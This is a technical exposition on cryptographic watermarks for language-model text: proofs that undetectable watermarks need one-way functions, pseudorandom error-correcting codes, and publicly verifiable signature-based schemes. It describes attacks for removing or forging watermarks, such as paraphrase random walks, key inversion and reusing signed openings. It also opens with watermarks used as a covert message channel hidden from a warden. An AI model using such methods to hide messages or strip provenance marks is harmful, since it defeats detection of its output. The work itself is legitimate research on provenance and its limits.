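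Alice can use an undetectable watermark to hide messages. She sends a watermarked response for each 1 and an unwatermarked response for each 0, and Bob reads the bits with the detector. A warden who could tell that she was hiding messages would have detected the watermark. Each response hides only one bit, but she can reuse the same key until she has hidden far more bits than the key contains, and the theorem then yields a one-way function. A more direct argument makes it easier to see which properties of the watermark this result depends on.

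### Searching every key

An observer with unlimited computing power could send the same prompt t times and run the detector on all the responses with every possible key. The observer would conclude that the model is watermarked if some key flags every response.

If the model is marked, the operator's own key will almost certainly flag them all. Now suppose it is unmarked, and that with any given key the detector flags an unmarked response with probability at most ε. The responses are independent, so the chance that a given key flags all t of them is at most εᵗ. If keys are K bits long there are 2^K of them, so the chance that any key at all flags every response is at most

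2^K · εᵗ.

With a 256-bit key and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, this bound is above 1 for 12 responses, so it is uninformative. For 13 responses it is about 12%, and each further response divides it by a million. For 20 responses it is about 2^(−143). If the detector has a higher false-alarm rate, the observer only has to collect more text. At a rate of one in 100, the observer needs 60 responses to reach the same bound of about 2^(−143).

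The argument also works if the detector misses some marked responses. If it catches nine in ten, the observer can collect 40 responses and look for a key that flags at least half of them. There are fewer than 2⁴⁰ ways to choose which responses a key flags, so with a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the chance that any key flags half of 40 unmarked responses is at most 2²⁵⁶ · 2⁴⁰ · 10^(−120), or about 2^(−103).

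Christ and colleagues published a version of this search. Their observer draws samples from the original model and from the model under test. For each key, it compares the share of flagged responses in the two sets. The search works even if the software marks only a small fraction of responses. The number of samples is polynomial in the key length and in one over that fraction, but the running time is exponential in the key length. They concluded that a watermark can be undetectable only to observers with limited computing power. Getting from this conclusion to a one-way function takes one more step.

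### From a statistical gap to a one-way function

Suppose two programs each produce a bundle of 20 responses. One runs the unmarked model 20 times, and the other draws a random key and runs the marked model 20 times with it. The key search shows that the two kinds of bundle are statistically far apart, so an observer with enough time could nearly always tell which program produced a given bundle. If the watermark is undetectable, however, no efficient observer can tell the bundles apart.

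Goldreich (1990), in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, proved that two distributions like this exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do, as long as efficient programs can sample from both. The condition is essential because Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk had already shown by a counting argument, with no hardness assumption, that some distributions are far apart but no efficient observer can distinguish them. No efficient program can sample from both of theirs, so they can't be used to build a generator.

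In Goldreich's proof, the false entropy comes from the difference between the two distributions. A coin toss decides whether to produce a marked or an unmarked bundle, and a label of 0 or 1 records which it was. Hardly any bundle could plausibly have come from both distributions, so the text almost always determines the label, and the label adds almost no entropy. If a new coin toss chose the label instead, the label would be independent of the text and would add a full bit. An efficient observer can't tell correct labels from random ones, because that would require telling marked bundles from unmarked ones. To such an observer, a correctly labelled bundle therefore appears to have about one more bit of entropy than it does.

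Goldreich turned this into a generator using a method that Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby had invented. Suppose the program that produces labelled bundles uses 1,000 random bits, and its output has 300 bits of entropy but looks as if it had 301. Given the output, about 700 bits of the program's randomness remain undetermined, and a random hash function can extract nearly all of them as fresh random bits. Together, the output and the extracted bits look as if they had 1,001 bits of entropy, though the program started with only 1,000. Hashing loses a little each time, so the construction runs many copies of the program until the gains outweigh the losses. A final hash produces a string that looks uniformly random and has more bits than the construction started with. This is a pseudorandom generator, and every pseudorandom generator is a one-way function.

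Together, the key search of Christ and colleagues and Goldreich's theorem show that a reusable undetectable watermark implies that one-way functions exist. Like all statements about efficient algorithms, this applies to schemes defined for every key length, because a user with enough time could find any particular 256-bit key by trying every possibility.

### What each condition contributes

The argument works only if the key is short compared with the text it marks. The bound 2^K · εᵗ falls below 1 only when t · log₂(1/ε) exceeds K, so at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, each response offsets about 20 bits of key. With a one-gigabyte key, the argument doesn't apply until the observer has about 400 million responses. If the operator adds enough fresh random key for each response, the bound never falls below 1, so the proof doesn't cover watermarks with one-time keys. Steganography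 has a similar distinction between long and short keys. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) presents a basic scheme that is a counterpart of the one-time pad, and uses a pseudorandom generator only to stretch a short shared seed for longer messages.

Reuse matters because it gives the observer more evidence about the key, but one long response can provide as much evidence as many short ones. If the key has 256 bits and the detector's false-alarm rate on a long text is 2^(−300), the bound for a single response is 2^256 × 2^(−300) = 2^(−44). A scheme that marks one very long text with a short key therefore also needs a one-way function, even if the operator discards the key afterwards.

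Without soundness, a watermark needs no hardness assumption. The operator could leave the model unchanged and use a detector that flags every text as watermarked. This scheme is perfectly undetectable and never misses a response from the model.

The simple search can also fail because soundness is defined as an average over keys, which allows a few bad keys that flag everything. If any exist, an observer searching for a key that fits will always find one, even when the text is unmarked. The observer can avoid this by collecting 200 responses from the original model as well as 200 from the model under test, and looking for a key that flags all of the second batch and none of the first. Suppose both batches are unmarked, and a given key flags unmarked text with probability q. The chance that this key separates the batches is q²⁰⁰ · (1 − q)²⁰⁰, which is at most 4^(−200) for any q. With 2²⁵⁶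 keys, the chance that at least one separates them is at most 2^(−144). If the second batch is marked, the operator's key will separate them unless it is one of the rare bad keys.

The proof also needs a prompt whose responses have enough entropy to carry a mark. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, calculated exactly how much entropy detection requires. If the watermark doesn't change the distribution of a response at all, and the detector may wrongly flag unmarked text with probability at most α, then the lowest possible probability of missing a marked response is

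the sum, over all responses x, of max(Q(x) − α, 0),

where Q(x) is the model's probability of giving response x. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally likely answers and α is one in a million. Each answer contributes 0.001 − 0.000001 to the sum, so even the best detector misses 99.9% of marked answers. To miss none, the model must give no answer a probability above one in a million, which means at least 20 bits of entropy.

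### When nobody outside has the model

Goldreich's theorem requires efficient programs for both distributions, and a program that writes marked text has to run the language model. If the model's weights are secret, someone outside the company can only send the model prompts and read its answers. Theorists call this oracle access.

The same issue led to a dispute over the steganography theorem, which people often summarised as saying that steganography and cryptography are equivalent. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016), in *Hard Communication Channels for Steganography*, showed that this is wrong in general. If the channel is a stream of holiday photographs, Alice can take another photograph, but nobody has a program that samples from the same distribution. A hidden-message scheme for photographs therefore doesn't automatically give a one-way function that a computer can evaluate. They had shown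 earlier that secure steganography is possible on any channel, without an unproven assumption, if Alice's software may run for longer than polynomial time, which Hopper and colleagues' definition allowed.

Their main counterexample has efficient software and a channel of digitally signed messages. Alice can obtain samples of messages with valid signatures, but she can't sign anything herself. To hide many bits in each message, she has to be able to send far more different messages than she could ever collect as samples, so she has to produce new ones. The warden can check signatures with the public key, so her software would have to forge a valid signature for each new message. Berndt and Liśkiewicz used a signature scheme that is secure if any signature scheme is, so efficient high-capacity steganography on this channel would show that one-way functions do not exist, which is the opposite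 of what the popular summary would predict.

The counterexample doesn't apply to watermarks. A watermark needs to hide only one fact about a whole response, and can do so by choosing among texts the model would write anyway. Berndt and Liśkiewicz also confirmed that steganography does imply one-way functions when an efficient program can sample from the channel. A language model is such a program, so the necessity proof holds for an observer who has the weights.

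When the observer lacks the weights, the proof gives only a function that can't be computed without querying the model and is hard to invert even with those queries. The hardness might come from the model itself. Suppose a model answers numbered prompts with entries from a truly random table, far too long for anyone to copy. The marking software and the detector could use the table as their pseudorandom function, with the key determining which entries they look up. An attacker could query the same table but would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ keys. This watermark would be undetectable even if P equalled NP, in which case no ordinary one-way function would exist. No real model contains such a table, but the example rules out a proof that undetectable watermarks require ordinary one-way functions for every secret model.

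The example relies on a detector that queries the model. The detector in the Christ–Gunn–Zamir scheme needs only the text and the key, and a weaker conclusion holds for schemes of this kind. Finding a key that separates 200 marked responses from 200 unmarked ones is an NP problem, because anyone can check a proposed key by running the detector. If P equalled NP, an attacker could find such a key efficiently without the model's weights. So even with a secret model, an undetectable watermark of this kind implies that P ≠ NP. This conclusion doesn't rule out Heuristica or Pessiland, Impagliazzo's worlds in which some NP problems are hard but one-way functions do not exist. In those worlds, an attacker is only guaranteed to be able to invert functions they can compute, and they can't compute the function from keys to responses when the model is secret.

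Even if the weights are secret, the watermark still implies ordinary one-way functions when an attacker knows the training program and the data and lacks only the random choices made during training. One efficient program can then turn those choices into finished responses, computing the weights as an intermediate step, so Goldreich's theorem applies again.

### What an attacker could do without one-way functions

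The key search takes exponential time, so it does not threaten any watermark in practice. If one-way functions did not exist, an attacker could get the same result efficiently. Impagliazzo and Luby showed in 1989 that, in that case, for any efficiently computable function f, an efficient algorithm can take f(x) for a random x and return an almost uniformly random choice from all the inputs that produce it, which is stronger than finding an arbitrary one. The error can be smaller than one over any chosen polynomial, though the theorem establishes this only for infinitely many input lengths, not all.

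The function to invert takes a key and the marking software's coin tosses, and outputs t responses to a prompt. An attacker who has the model can compute it. Given t real responses, the attacker inverts the function to get a key k′ and coin tosses that together would have produced them. This key may differ from the operator's key k, but it is a random draw from all the keys that could have produced the responses, with each key's chance of being drawn equal to its probability given those responses.

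This is enough to win the undetectability game with 20 queries. If the responses are marked, k′ flags all of them about as reliably as the operator's key does. If they are unmarked, the inversion algorithm may return any key, but the chance that any key flags all 20 is about 2^(−143). This figure leaves aside the bad keys that a second batch would expose. The attack therefore gives another proof that an undetectable watermark needs one-way functions, without building a generator. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, makes the same connection by stating that if a watermark is undetectable, nobody can learn its detection key.

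To recognise marked text in future, the attacker needs more responses. A key is poor if it misses more than 1% of the responses that the operator marks with k. The chance that a given poor key flags all of t observed responses is at most 0.99ᵗ. For 20,000 responses and 256-bit keys, the chance that at least one poor key flags them all is below one in ten billion. A key that flags all 20,000 will therefore almost certainly recognise at least 99% of later ones. It will also rarely flag unmarked text, since k′ has nearly the same distribution as a key the operator might have drawn. With this working detector, the attacker could, for example, rewrite a response until the mark was gone.

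The attacker can also use k′ to forge the mark. Given the observed responses, k and k′ are like two independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them changes no probabilities. The operator's detector is therefore as likely to flag a text the attacker writes with k′ as a detector using k′ is to flag a text the operator writes with k. If the attacker can recognise 99% of the operator's marked responses, then 99% of the attacker's forgeries will pass, give or take the small error in the inversion.

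This guarantee covers only prompts like the ones behind the observed responses. An attacker who has collected only marked recipes has no assurance that a forged news report would pass, and would need to collect marked news reports first. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* notes that someone who can write marked text at will could produce large amounts of it to discredit the detector. A company could also no longer disown a text by showing that it lacks the mark, since an attacker could add the mark to anything.

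Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum proved a more general result in *Learning to Impersonate* (2006). Alice and Bob share a secret that lets Alice recognise Bob. Eve watches them for a while and then tries to pass as Bob. Naor and Rothblum showed that an efficient Eve can learn to impersonate every efficient Bob exactly when one-way functions do not exist. For a watermark, the marking software is Bob and the detector is Alice. The theorem holds even if the shared secret changes after every exchange. So without one-way functions, it would not help an operator to compute each day's key from the previous day's, because everything the software writes would still depend on one short initial secret.

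## Pseudorandom codes: watermarks that survive editing

A single wrong bit in the seed can prevent the detector from finding the Christ–Gunn–Zamir watermark. Engineers usually handle wrong bits with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can still read it after some bits have changed. But this redundancy creates a pattern in the text, and a user who can find the pattern can detect the watermark.

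*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) avoids this conflict by using a pseudorandom code. Such a code produces strings, called codewords, that no efficient algorithm without the key can tell from random bits, even after seeing polynomially many of them. A decoder with the key can recognise a codeword even when many of its bits are wrong. A watermark only needs to carry the message "marked", so the decoder just has to answer yes or no.

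### Counting secret parity checks

The secret key is a long list of parity checks. Each check is a set of a few positions in the codeword, such as 3, 17, 40, 58 and 91, and it holds if the number of 1s in those positions is even. In a random string, each check holds with probability one half. The encoder picks a random string that satisfies every check, then flips some of its bits at random. Without these errors, anyone with enough codewords could find the checks by linear algebra. The detector counts how many checks hold.

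Suppose each check involves five positions, and 10% of the bits have flipped, counting both the encoder's errors and any later damage. A check still holds if an even number of its five bits flipped. The chance of no flips is 59.0%, of two flips 7.3%, and of four flips 0.05%, which makes 66.4% in total. The general formula is

(1 + (1 − 2 × 0.1)⁵) / 2 = (1 + 0.8⁵) / 2,

where 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. Over 1,000 checks, the damaged codeword satisfies about 664 and a random string about 500. The standard deviation is about 16, so the gap is about 10 standard deviations.

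With r checks, Christ and Gunn's detector requires more than r/2 + r^(3/4) of them to hold. For 1,000 checks the threshold is about 678, which the codeword in the example would usually miss. For 10,000 checks it is 6,000, and the codeword would satisfy about 6,640. A string of zeros satisfies every possible check, so the detector would always flag it. To prevent this, the key includes a random mask, which the encoder adds to every codeword and the detector removes.

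Checks with more positions are more fragile but harder for an attacker to find. If each check had 20 positions instead of five, the detector would need about 750,000 checks for the same 10 standard deviations, because 0.8²⁰ is about 0.012. An attacker can search for checks by trying every possible one and seeing whether it holds in more than half of the codewords. A codeword of 10,000 bits has about 1.7 × 10¹¹ possible three-position checks, which is few enough for an ordinary computer to try, but about 10⁴² possible 13-position checks.

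Christ and Gunn set the number of positions in each check in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the codeword. This is about the largest number that still lets the detector tolerate a constant rate of errors. An attacker then needs about n^(log n) steps to try every check. This is quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential.

### Turning codewords into text

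The software draws a fresh codeword for each response and uses it in place of random numbers. As before, let p be the model's probability that the next binary digit is 1, and let x be the codeword's bit at the same position. If p is at most one half, the software writes 1 with probability 2px. If p is larger, it writes 1 with probability 1 − 2(1 − x)(1 − p).

Suppose p is 30%. If the code bit is 0, the software writes 0, and if the code bit is 1, it writes 1 with probability 60%. If the code bits were fair coin tosses, the software would write a 1 here exactly 30% of the time, as the original model does. Anyone who could tell the marked model from the original could therefore tell the pseudorandom codewords from random bits, so the watermark is undetectable.

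The digit in the text also matches the code bit 80% of the time. In general, the two match with probability 1/2 + min(p, 1 − p). The text is therefore a damaged copy of the codeword, so the detector can run its checks directly on the text without an intact seed.

When the text is predictable, the copy is less accurate. At p = 30%, a fifth of the bits are wrong before any editing. If a further 10% flip at random, the number raised to the fifth power falls from 0.8 to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and 0.48⁵ is about 0.025. The detector then needs about 154,000 checks for a gap of 10 standard deviations. Christ and Gunn's construction has fewer checks than bits, so the text would have to be longer than 154,000 bits.

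Christ and Gunn proved that, if the text has enough entropy, the detector tolerates random substitutions at any constant rate below one half. Using many short codewords in a row also lets the watermark survive cropping.

Deletions are harder because each one shifts all the later bits. Christ and Gunn replace every bit of the codeword with a long block of random bits whose majority equals that bit. A random block of 10,000 bits has on average about 80 more of one digit than of the other. If someone deletes bits at random, the detector cuts what remains into equal blocks and takes the majority of each. The new blocks mostly overlap the old ones, so their majorities still tend to agree with the codeword, and the parity checks still work despite the remaining errors.

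This version survives random deletions at any constant rate below 100%, provided the text also doesn't repeat words too often. It resists the emoji attack even if the model inserts the emojis at random places. Christ and Gunn knew of no way to protect the hash-based schemes against this variant.

### What the proof assumes

The codewords look random because of a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN). Someone picks a secret string of bits and answers random questions about it. Each question is whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, and a fixed share of the answers are wrong. If every answer were right, linear algebra would quickly recover the secret. Cryptographers believe that when, say, 10% of the answers are wrong, no efficient algorithm can even tell them from coin tosses. If they are right, one-way functions exist, because the function that takes the questions,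 the secret and the errors and outputs the questions and answers is hard to invert. Nobody knows how to prove that LPN is hard by assuming only that one-way functions exist.

Each codeword is a list of such answers, one for each question in a fixed set that the operator prepares during setup. To write a codeword, the encoder picks a new secret and answers every question, with some errors. If the questions were random, LPN would make the codewords look random even to someone who knew the questions. But the operator has to choose questions that make the secret parity checks hold, and the proof must show that nobody can tell them from random ones. Christ and Gunn do this in two ways, so only one of two assumptions has to be true.

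The first is that LPN with an n-bit secret is hard for every attacker who runs for time 2^O(√n). This is stronger than the usual assumption, which covers only polynomial time, and it allows very short secrets. In a codeword of N bits, there are about N^(log N) = 2^(log² N) ways to choose a check of log N positions, so each choice involves about log² N random bits (196 for N = 16,384). If the secrets are somewhat shorter than that, this randomness makes the questions almost perfectly random, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. When n ≈ log² N, time polynomial in N is 2^O(√n), so LPN has to be hard for at least that long.

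The second assumption is that LPN and another problem, planted XOR, are both hard for polynomial-time attackers. The planted XOR problem is to distinguish a random table of bits from one in which about log n secretly chosen rows add up to an even number in every column. The planted XOR assumption is newer, and the first version of the paper used it with parameters for which it is false. An anonymous reviewer noticed that a known theorem ruled out those parameters, and Christ and Gunn switched to tables with fewer columns.

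Both assumptions concern undetectability. The detector counts satisfied checks, which takes only ordinary statistics, so soundness and robustness to random errors hold even if LPN is easy. But an attacker who recovered the checks, by solving LPN or by searching, could break them with a few well-chosen edits.

### Later codes

Several groups have since tried to weaken the assumptions or make the codes more robust. In *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), Golowich and Moitra handled insertions, deletions and substitutions wherever an attacker chooses to make them. Each letter of their codeword points to a position in an ordinary pseudorandom codeword. The order of the letters doesn't matter, so an insertion or deletion has only a small effect. They assume the existence of pseudorandom functions that need to look random only on random inputs, and whose output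 bits each depend on only about log n input bits. Their alphabet grows with the length of the code, so every word of the text must have a lot of entropy, but ordinary text has only about one bit per word.

Ghentiyala and Guruswami (2024), in *New constructions of pseudorandom codes*, looked for other assumptions. One of their codes relaxes the planted XOR assumption, so that the hidden rows add up to a slightly noisy string instead of exactly zero. Another replaces both of Christ and Gunn's assumptions. It assumes that a small structure hidden in a large random network is hard to notice, and that a particular generator, in which each output bit depends on five input bits, is pseudorandom. Its guarantee is weaker, since an attacker's advantage shrinks towards zero but may not be negligible. A third code needs no unproven assumption, but it is secure only against attackers who read the codewords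 once, as a stream, and have less than about n^1.5 bits of memory, which is less than most generative models use to write the text.

These codes do not protect against an attacker who adapts, who could submit many edited versions of a response to the detector and use the results to choose the next edit. In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024) designed codes that withstand this. Even an attacker who can use the encoder and decoder freely must be unable to tell them from an ideal pair. The ideal encoder outputs truly random strings and records them, and the ideal decoder accepts only strings close to a recorded one. According to *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, the new codes tolerate any constant error rate below one quarter. Their security rests on the assumption that a version of LPN with a fixed number of wrong answers is hard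 even for attackers with more than polynomial time.

*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker could break all the earlier codes in quasipolynomial time by searching for a small hidden structure. In practice the search can be much faster. One image watermark uses checks of only three positions, so an attacker can find the key in about n³ steps. The paper also proves that a wide class of similar designs has the same weakness.

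Their own code starts from a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code whose codewords list the values of a polynomial at many points. The secret key shuffles the positions and, separately at each position, the symbols of the alphabet. The encoder then adds random errors. Under the permuted codes conjecture, the result looks random for any linear code in which every check involves at least n^c of the n positions, for some constant c > 0, so that an attacker has no short checks to find.

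This conjecture is new, but it follows from the "permuted puzzles" conjecture, which other cryptographers had proposed for private database searches. Christ, Golowich and colleagues also proved, without any assumption, that if the alphabet is small, a number of codewords proportional to log n is almost perfectly random. This result doesn't cover the large-alphabet Reed–Solomon codes that they use to handle edits. They also found that leaving out any one of the three kinds of scrambling can make the code insecure. For example, if the symbols aren't shuffled, an attacker can find a polynomial equation that links a few codewords position by position.

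If the conjecture is true, this gives the first undetectable text watermark that survives a constant rate of edits at realistic levels of entropy. The watermark survives even if the attacker has the detection key and unlimited computing power. But the rate of edits it is guaranteed to survive may be tiny. That rate shrinks roughly as the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy reduces it about 128-fold.

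Wang and Shang generate a watermark's random numbers with a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves at random between a fixed set of states and outputs symbols as it goes. In their practical version, the states form a ring, and each step moves forward by between one and d places. The detector searches for the path through the ring that best fits the text, allowing for insertions and deletions. They tested this version on two small language models, but they proved undetectability only for a separate theoretical construction. That proof assumes that a sparse form of LPN is hard, because an attacker who could learn to imitate the automaton could also solve LPN.

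### Could one-way functions be enough?

One-way functions give a code that tolerates a few errors. In Ghentiyala and Guruswami's warm-up construction, each codeword consists of many blocks, each a random string r followed by F(r), where F is a pseudorandom function. The detector looks for a single block in which the two halves still match. With 128 bits in each half and 1% of the bits flipped, about 7.6% of blocks survive intact, so 100 blocks will almost always include at least one. With 20% flipped, as happens in text where p is 30%, the detector would need about 6 × 10²⁴ blocks. Shortening r would help blocks survive, but the same r would then repeat and expose the code.

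Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025) proved in *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* that no black-box construction from one-way functions gives a pseudorandom code that tolerates a constant rate of random bit flips, so the weakness is not limited to one design. A black-box construction runs a cryptographic tool without looking inside it, and its security proof likewise treats any attacker as a program to be run. Most of cryptography works this way, including the tree that turns a pseudorandom generator into a pseudorandom function. The result also rules out black-box constructions from public-key encryption and nearly every other general-purpose tool. One-way functions are enough, however, if the error rate shrinks towards zero as the security parameter grows.

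The proof gives the encoder and decoder a truly random function that nobody else can use, and shows that it doesn't help them. The function is useful only if both look up its value at the same input, which the decoder has to work out from the damaged codeword. A few inputs may come up often, but the key could include the function's values at those inputs. Each of the other inputs corresponds to only a small share of the possible strings. Random errors can turn a codeword into strings from so many of these shares that the encoder can't predict which input the decoder will look up. The two could therefore manage without the random function. This would leave a code with a short key that is secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power, which is impossible because that attacker could try every key.

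In *Separating Pseudorandom Codes from Local Oracles* (2025), Döttling, Müller and Rajasree independently proved a similar result for binary codes and a narrower range of tools. They also showed that one-way functions are enough to build pseudorandom codes if the alphabet is large. This has limited use for text, because words rarely have enough entropy to carry a symbol from a large alphabet.

The formal argument describes an imaginary world in which one-way functions and the other tools exist but pseudorandom codes do not. A black-box construction would work in that world too, so there can't be one. Pseudorandom codes could still exist in the real world, and one-way functions could still imply them. If LPN is hard enough, both one-way functions and pseudorandom codes exist. A construction could also use the program of a one-way function instead of just running it, and cryptographers have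 got round other black-box separations this way.

It could also start from a problem with more structure. The argument does not apply to LPN because errors are already part of that problem. *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account of the second separation by one of its authors, says that the assumptions behind existing codes "already contain some form of noise-resilience or hidden coding structure".

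The separations apply to watermarks as well as codes. If a language model writes only random bits, an undetectable watermark for it that tolerates a constant rate of errors is a pseudorandom code. So a black-box construction that works for every model would have to rely on more than a general one-way function. The Christ–Gunn–Zamir watermark is consistent with this because it doesn't survive errors scattered throughout the text.

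### Public-key codes and Cryptomania

Christ and Gunn's code also lets the operator publish the set of questions so that anyone can write codewords, which an ordinary watermark doesn't need. Only the holder of the secret checks can recognise the codewords, which look random to everyone else, even those who know the questions.

A code of this kind gives public-key encryption. The recipient publishes the key for writing codewords and keeps the checks secret. The sender transmits a codeword to send a 1 and a string of random bits to send a 0. The recipient's decoder recognises the codeword, and by soundness it almost never mistakes random bits for a codeword. An eavesdropper with the public key can't tell codewords from random bits. For longer messages, the sender transmits one string per bit.

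Public-key pseudorandom codes can therefore exist only in Cryptomania, Impagliazzo's world with public-key encryption. If either of Christ and Gunn's assumptions is true, we live in Cryptomania. A secret-key code doesn't give public-key encryption in this way, because people without the key can't write codewords. The permuted codes are secret-key codes, and Christ, Golowich and colleagues don't know how to make their encoder public. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) presents the first public-key binary code that is robust to edits.

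### Limits that no assumption removes

If an editor replaces every bit of a marked text with a coin toss, about half the bits change and nothing is left of the original. A sound detector has to reject the result, because it is random text that has nothing to do with the key. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, turned this observation into an exact limit. For an alphabet of q symbols, no sound detector can reliably recognise marked text once an editor independently changes more than a share

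1 − 1/q

of the symbols. This is one half for bits and 90% for an alphabet of ten symbols. Accepting more false alarms doesn't help much. If the detector may flag half of all random strings, it still misses about half of the text that has been corrupted beyond the limit.

Both the limit and the matching positive result hold in all five of Impagliazzo's worlds. Below the limit, Francati and colleagues give simple schemes that need no hardness assumption, although their codewords don't have to look random over repeated use. For example, a detector that knows a secret string of 250,000 random bits can recognize a copy in which 49% of the bits have flipped, because the two still agree in 51% of positions, which is 10 standard deviations more than expected by chance.

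Changing half the bits of a text usually means rewriting it, but images are more vulnerable. Francati and colleagues tested an image watermark that hides a pseudorandom codeword in the signs of the random numbers the image generator starts from. Cropping and resizing the image flipped about half the signs and consistently erased the watermark, but the picture looked the same.

A more general argument, from Zhang and colleagues' *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), concerns attackers who preserve a text's quality but not its wording. The attacker has one tool that judges whether a response is still good enough and another that makes small changes that often preserve quality. For example, the attacker might have a small language model rewrite one random sentence of an essay at a time, and undo any change that makes the essay worse. If enough such steps can lead from any good response to any other,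 the result is eventually a nearly random choice from all the good responses. It then has almost no connection to the key, so a sound detector will not flag it, even though the attacker never solved LPN or inverted a one-way function.

The conclusion depends on the attacker being able to judge quality, which is easier for a holiday postcard than for a long mathematical proof. The small changes must also connect the good responses well enough for the walk to reach most of them in a reasonable time. The rewriting tool must not add the same watermark, so the attacker can't simply use the marked model. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging and adjusting a response is easier than writing a good one from scratch. If so, a weak model could strip the mark from a strong model's text.

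Christ, Golowich and colleagues accept that no watermark can resist every attacker, since a capable enough attacker could write an unmarked response alone. They therefore guarantee robustness only against attackers who make a limited number of edits. Francati and colleagues note that the random-walk argument doesn't establish how much editing it takes to remove the mark, so it is compatible with such guarantees. But these guarantees don't protect against a user who has another model paraphrase the whole text, or against the token-by-token attack on undetectable watermarks.

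## Watermarks that anyone can check but only the model's owner can write

All the watermarks described so far need a secret key for detection, so only the model's owner, or someone the owner trusts, can run the detector. That is enough for a company that wants to keep its own output out of its training data, but it gives outsiders weak evidence. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* gives the example of a company accused in court of generating an inappropriate text. If the company reports that its detector found no mark, the court has only the company's word for it. Secret keys also create a privacy problem, because someone who wants to know whether a model wrote the summary of their medical record would have to send the summary to the model's owner.

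If the company published the key, anyone could both check for the mark and write it, so the mark would not prove where a text came from. The court needs a scheme that, like a digital signature, has a private key for writing the mark and a public key for checking it.

### Signing text as the model writes it

One way to get such a scheme is to sign part of the response and hide the signature in the words that follow. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, this works as follows:

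1. The model writes a short opening block in the ordinary way.
2. The software hashes the block, condensing it into a short string of bits, and signs the hash with the private key.
3. It encodes the signature with an error-correcting code. Because codewords have a pattern, it then masks the codeword by adding a second hash of the opening block, bit by bit.
4. It hides the masked bits one at a time. For each bit, the model writes another block, and the software computes a one-bit hash of it. If the hash equals the bit, the software keeps the block. Otherwise it discards the block and has the model write another.

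About half of all blocks hash to the right bit, so each bit takes two attempts on average. Anyone with the public key can check a text by hashing the blocks to recover the bits, removing the mask, correcting any errors, and verifying the signature against the opening block. They don't need the model or any secret.

The method requires many plausible continuations for every block. Formally, it assumes that no block has a probability above 2^(−α), for some reasonably large α. If there are only four possible continuations, all equally likely, there is a one in eight chance that they all hash to the same bit. If the software needs the other bit, it will never find a suitable block. With a million equally likely continuations, the share that hash to 1 is typically within 0.05 percentage points of one half, so discarding those that hash to the wrong bit hardly changes the distribution of the text.

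Real text sometimes breaks the assumption. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "Rex". The software therefore stops after too many failed attempts, keeps the best block it has found, and leaves an error for the error-correcting code to fix.

The proof treats the hash functions as random oracles, which are truly random functions whose values anyone can look up. Real hash functions aren't truly random, because a truly random function has no short program. Cryptographers regard such a proof as good evidence that a design is sound, but it doesn't reduce the design's security to the hardness of a stated problem. The public key also contains a random string that goes into every hash, and only someone who has this string can notice the watermark. Because the key is public, undetectability here mainly protects the quality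 of the text.

### Length, speed and a short signed block

The experiments used BLS signatures, which are unusually short. The software had to hide 328 bits, or 360 when it allowed for two errors. This took about 1,000 tokens with 16-character blocks, and about 2,000 with 32-character blocks that each held two bits. The software had to stop the model from ending its response before the signature was complete, so an ordinary short answer can't carry this mark.

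The expected number of characters the model has to write, including those the software discards, is

2^β · (λ/β) · ℓ

where λ is here the number of bits to hide, β is the number of bits per block and ℓ is the length of a block. For 328 bits, one bit per block and 16 characters, this is 10,496 characters, half of which the software throws away. Two bits per block cost the same, because there are half as many blocks but each takes four attempts on average. Eight bits per block would cost 16 times as much. In the tests, generation was slower than for unmarked text but took about half as long as the same team's unoptimised version of the Christ–Gunn–Zamir scheme, which spends most of its time converting tokens to binary digits. When GPT-4 Turbo graded 250 completions from each method out of 100, the averages all fell between 27 and 40, and no method was clearly better than the others. The grades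 varied so widely that a small loss of quality could have gone unnoticed.

This watermark breaks easily. Changing one character of the opening block changes its hash, and the signature no longer matches. Changing a later block is almost as bad. Each one-bit hash also covers the blocks before it, so about half the later bits flip. The proof guarantees detection only if a passage about twice as long as one signed unit survives untouched, which means at least 2,000 tokens in these experiments.

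A more serious weakness is that the signature covers only the opening block, which at thirty-two characters is about as long as "The mayor announced on Tuesday". Someone could copy a genuine opening, read off the hidden bits that follow it, and have another model write a different story whose blocks encode the same bits. This would take no more work than the owner's software does. The attack doesn't contradict the proof, which counts a text as forged only if it shares no run of ℓ tokens with a genuine response. The paper describes a similar attack, and its scheme includes earlier blocks in each hash so that nobody can swap a single block in the middle. But an attacker can still rewrite everything after the opening. A longer signed block would leave less text open to this.

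### Why public checking needs one-way functions

A publicly checkable watermark can be unforgeable only if one-way functions exist. Digital signatures require them for the same reason. Let f be the function from the random bits used in key generation to the public key. An attacker who can invert f can find bits that produce the operator's public key and use them to generate a private key. This may not be the operator's private key, but the detector uses only the public key, so text written with the attacker's key passes. To prevent this, f must be a one-way function.

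This argument has a small gap. Completeness may fail for a few rare keys, and the attacker's inversion method might always return one of them. Impagliazzo and Luby's theorem closes the gap by showing that, without one-way functions, the attacker can draw s′ almost uniformly from all the bit strings that produce the public key. The attacker's key pair therefore works nearly as reliably as an honest one.

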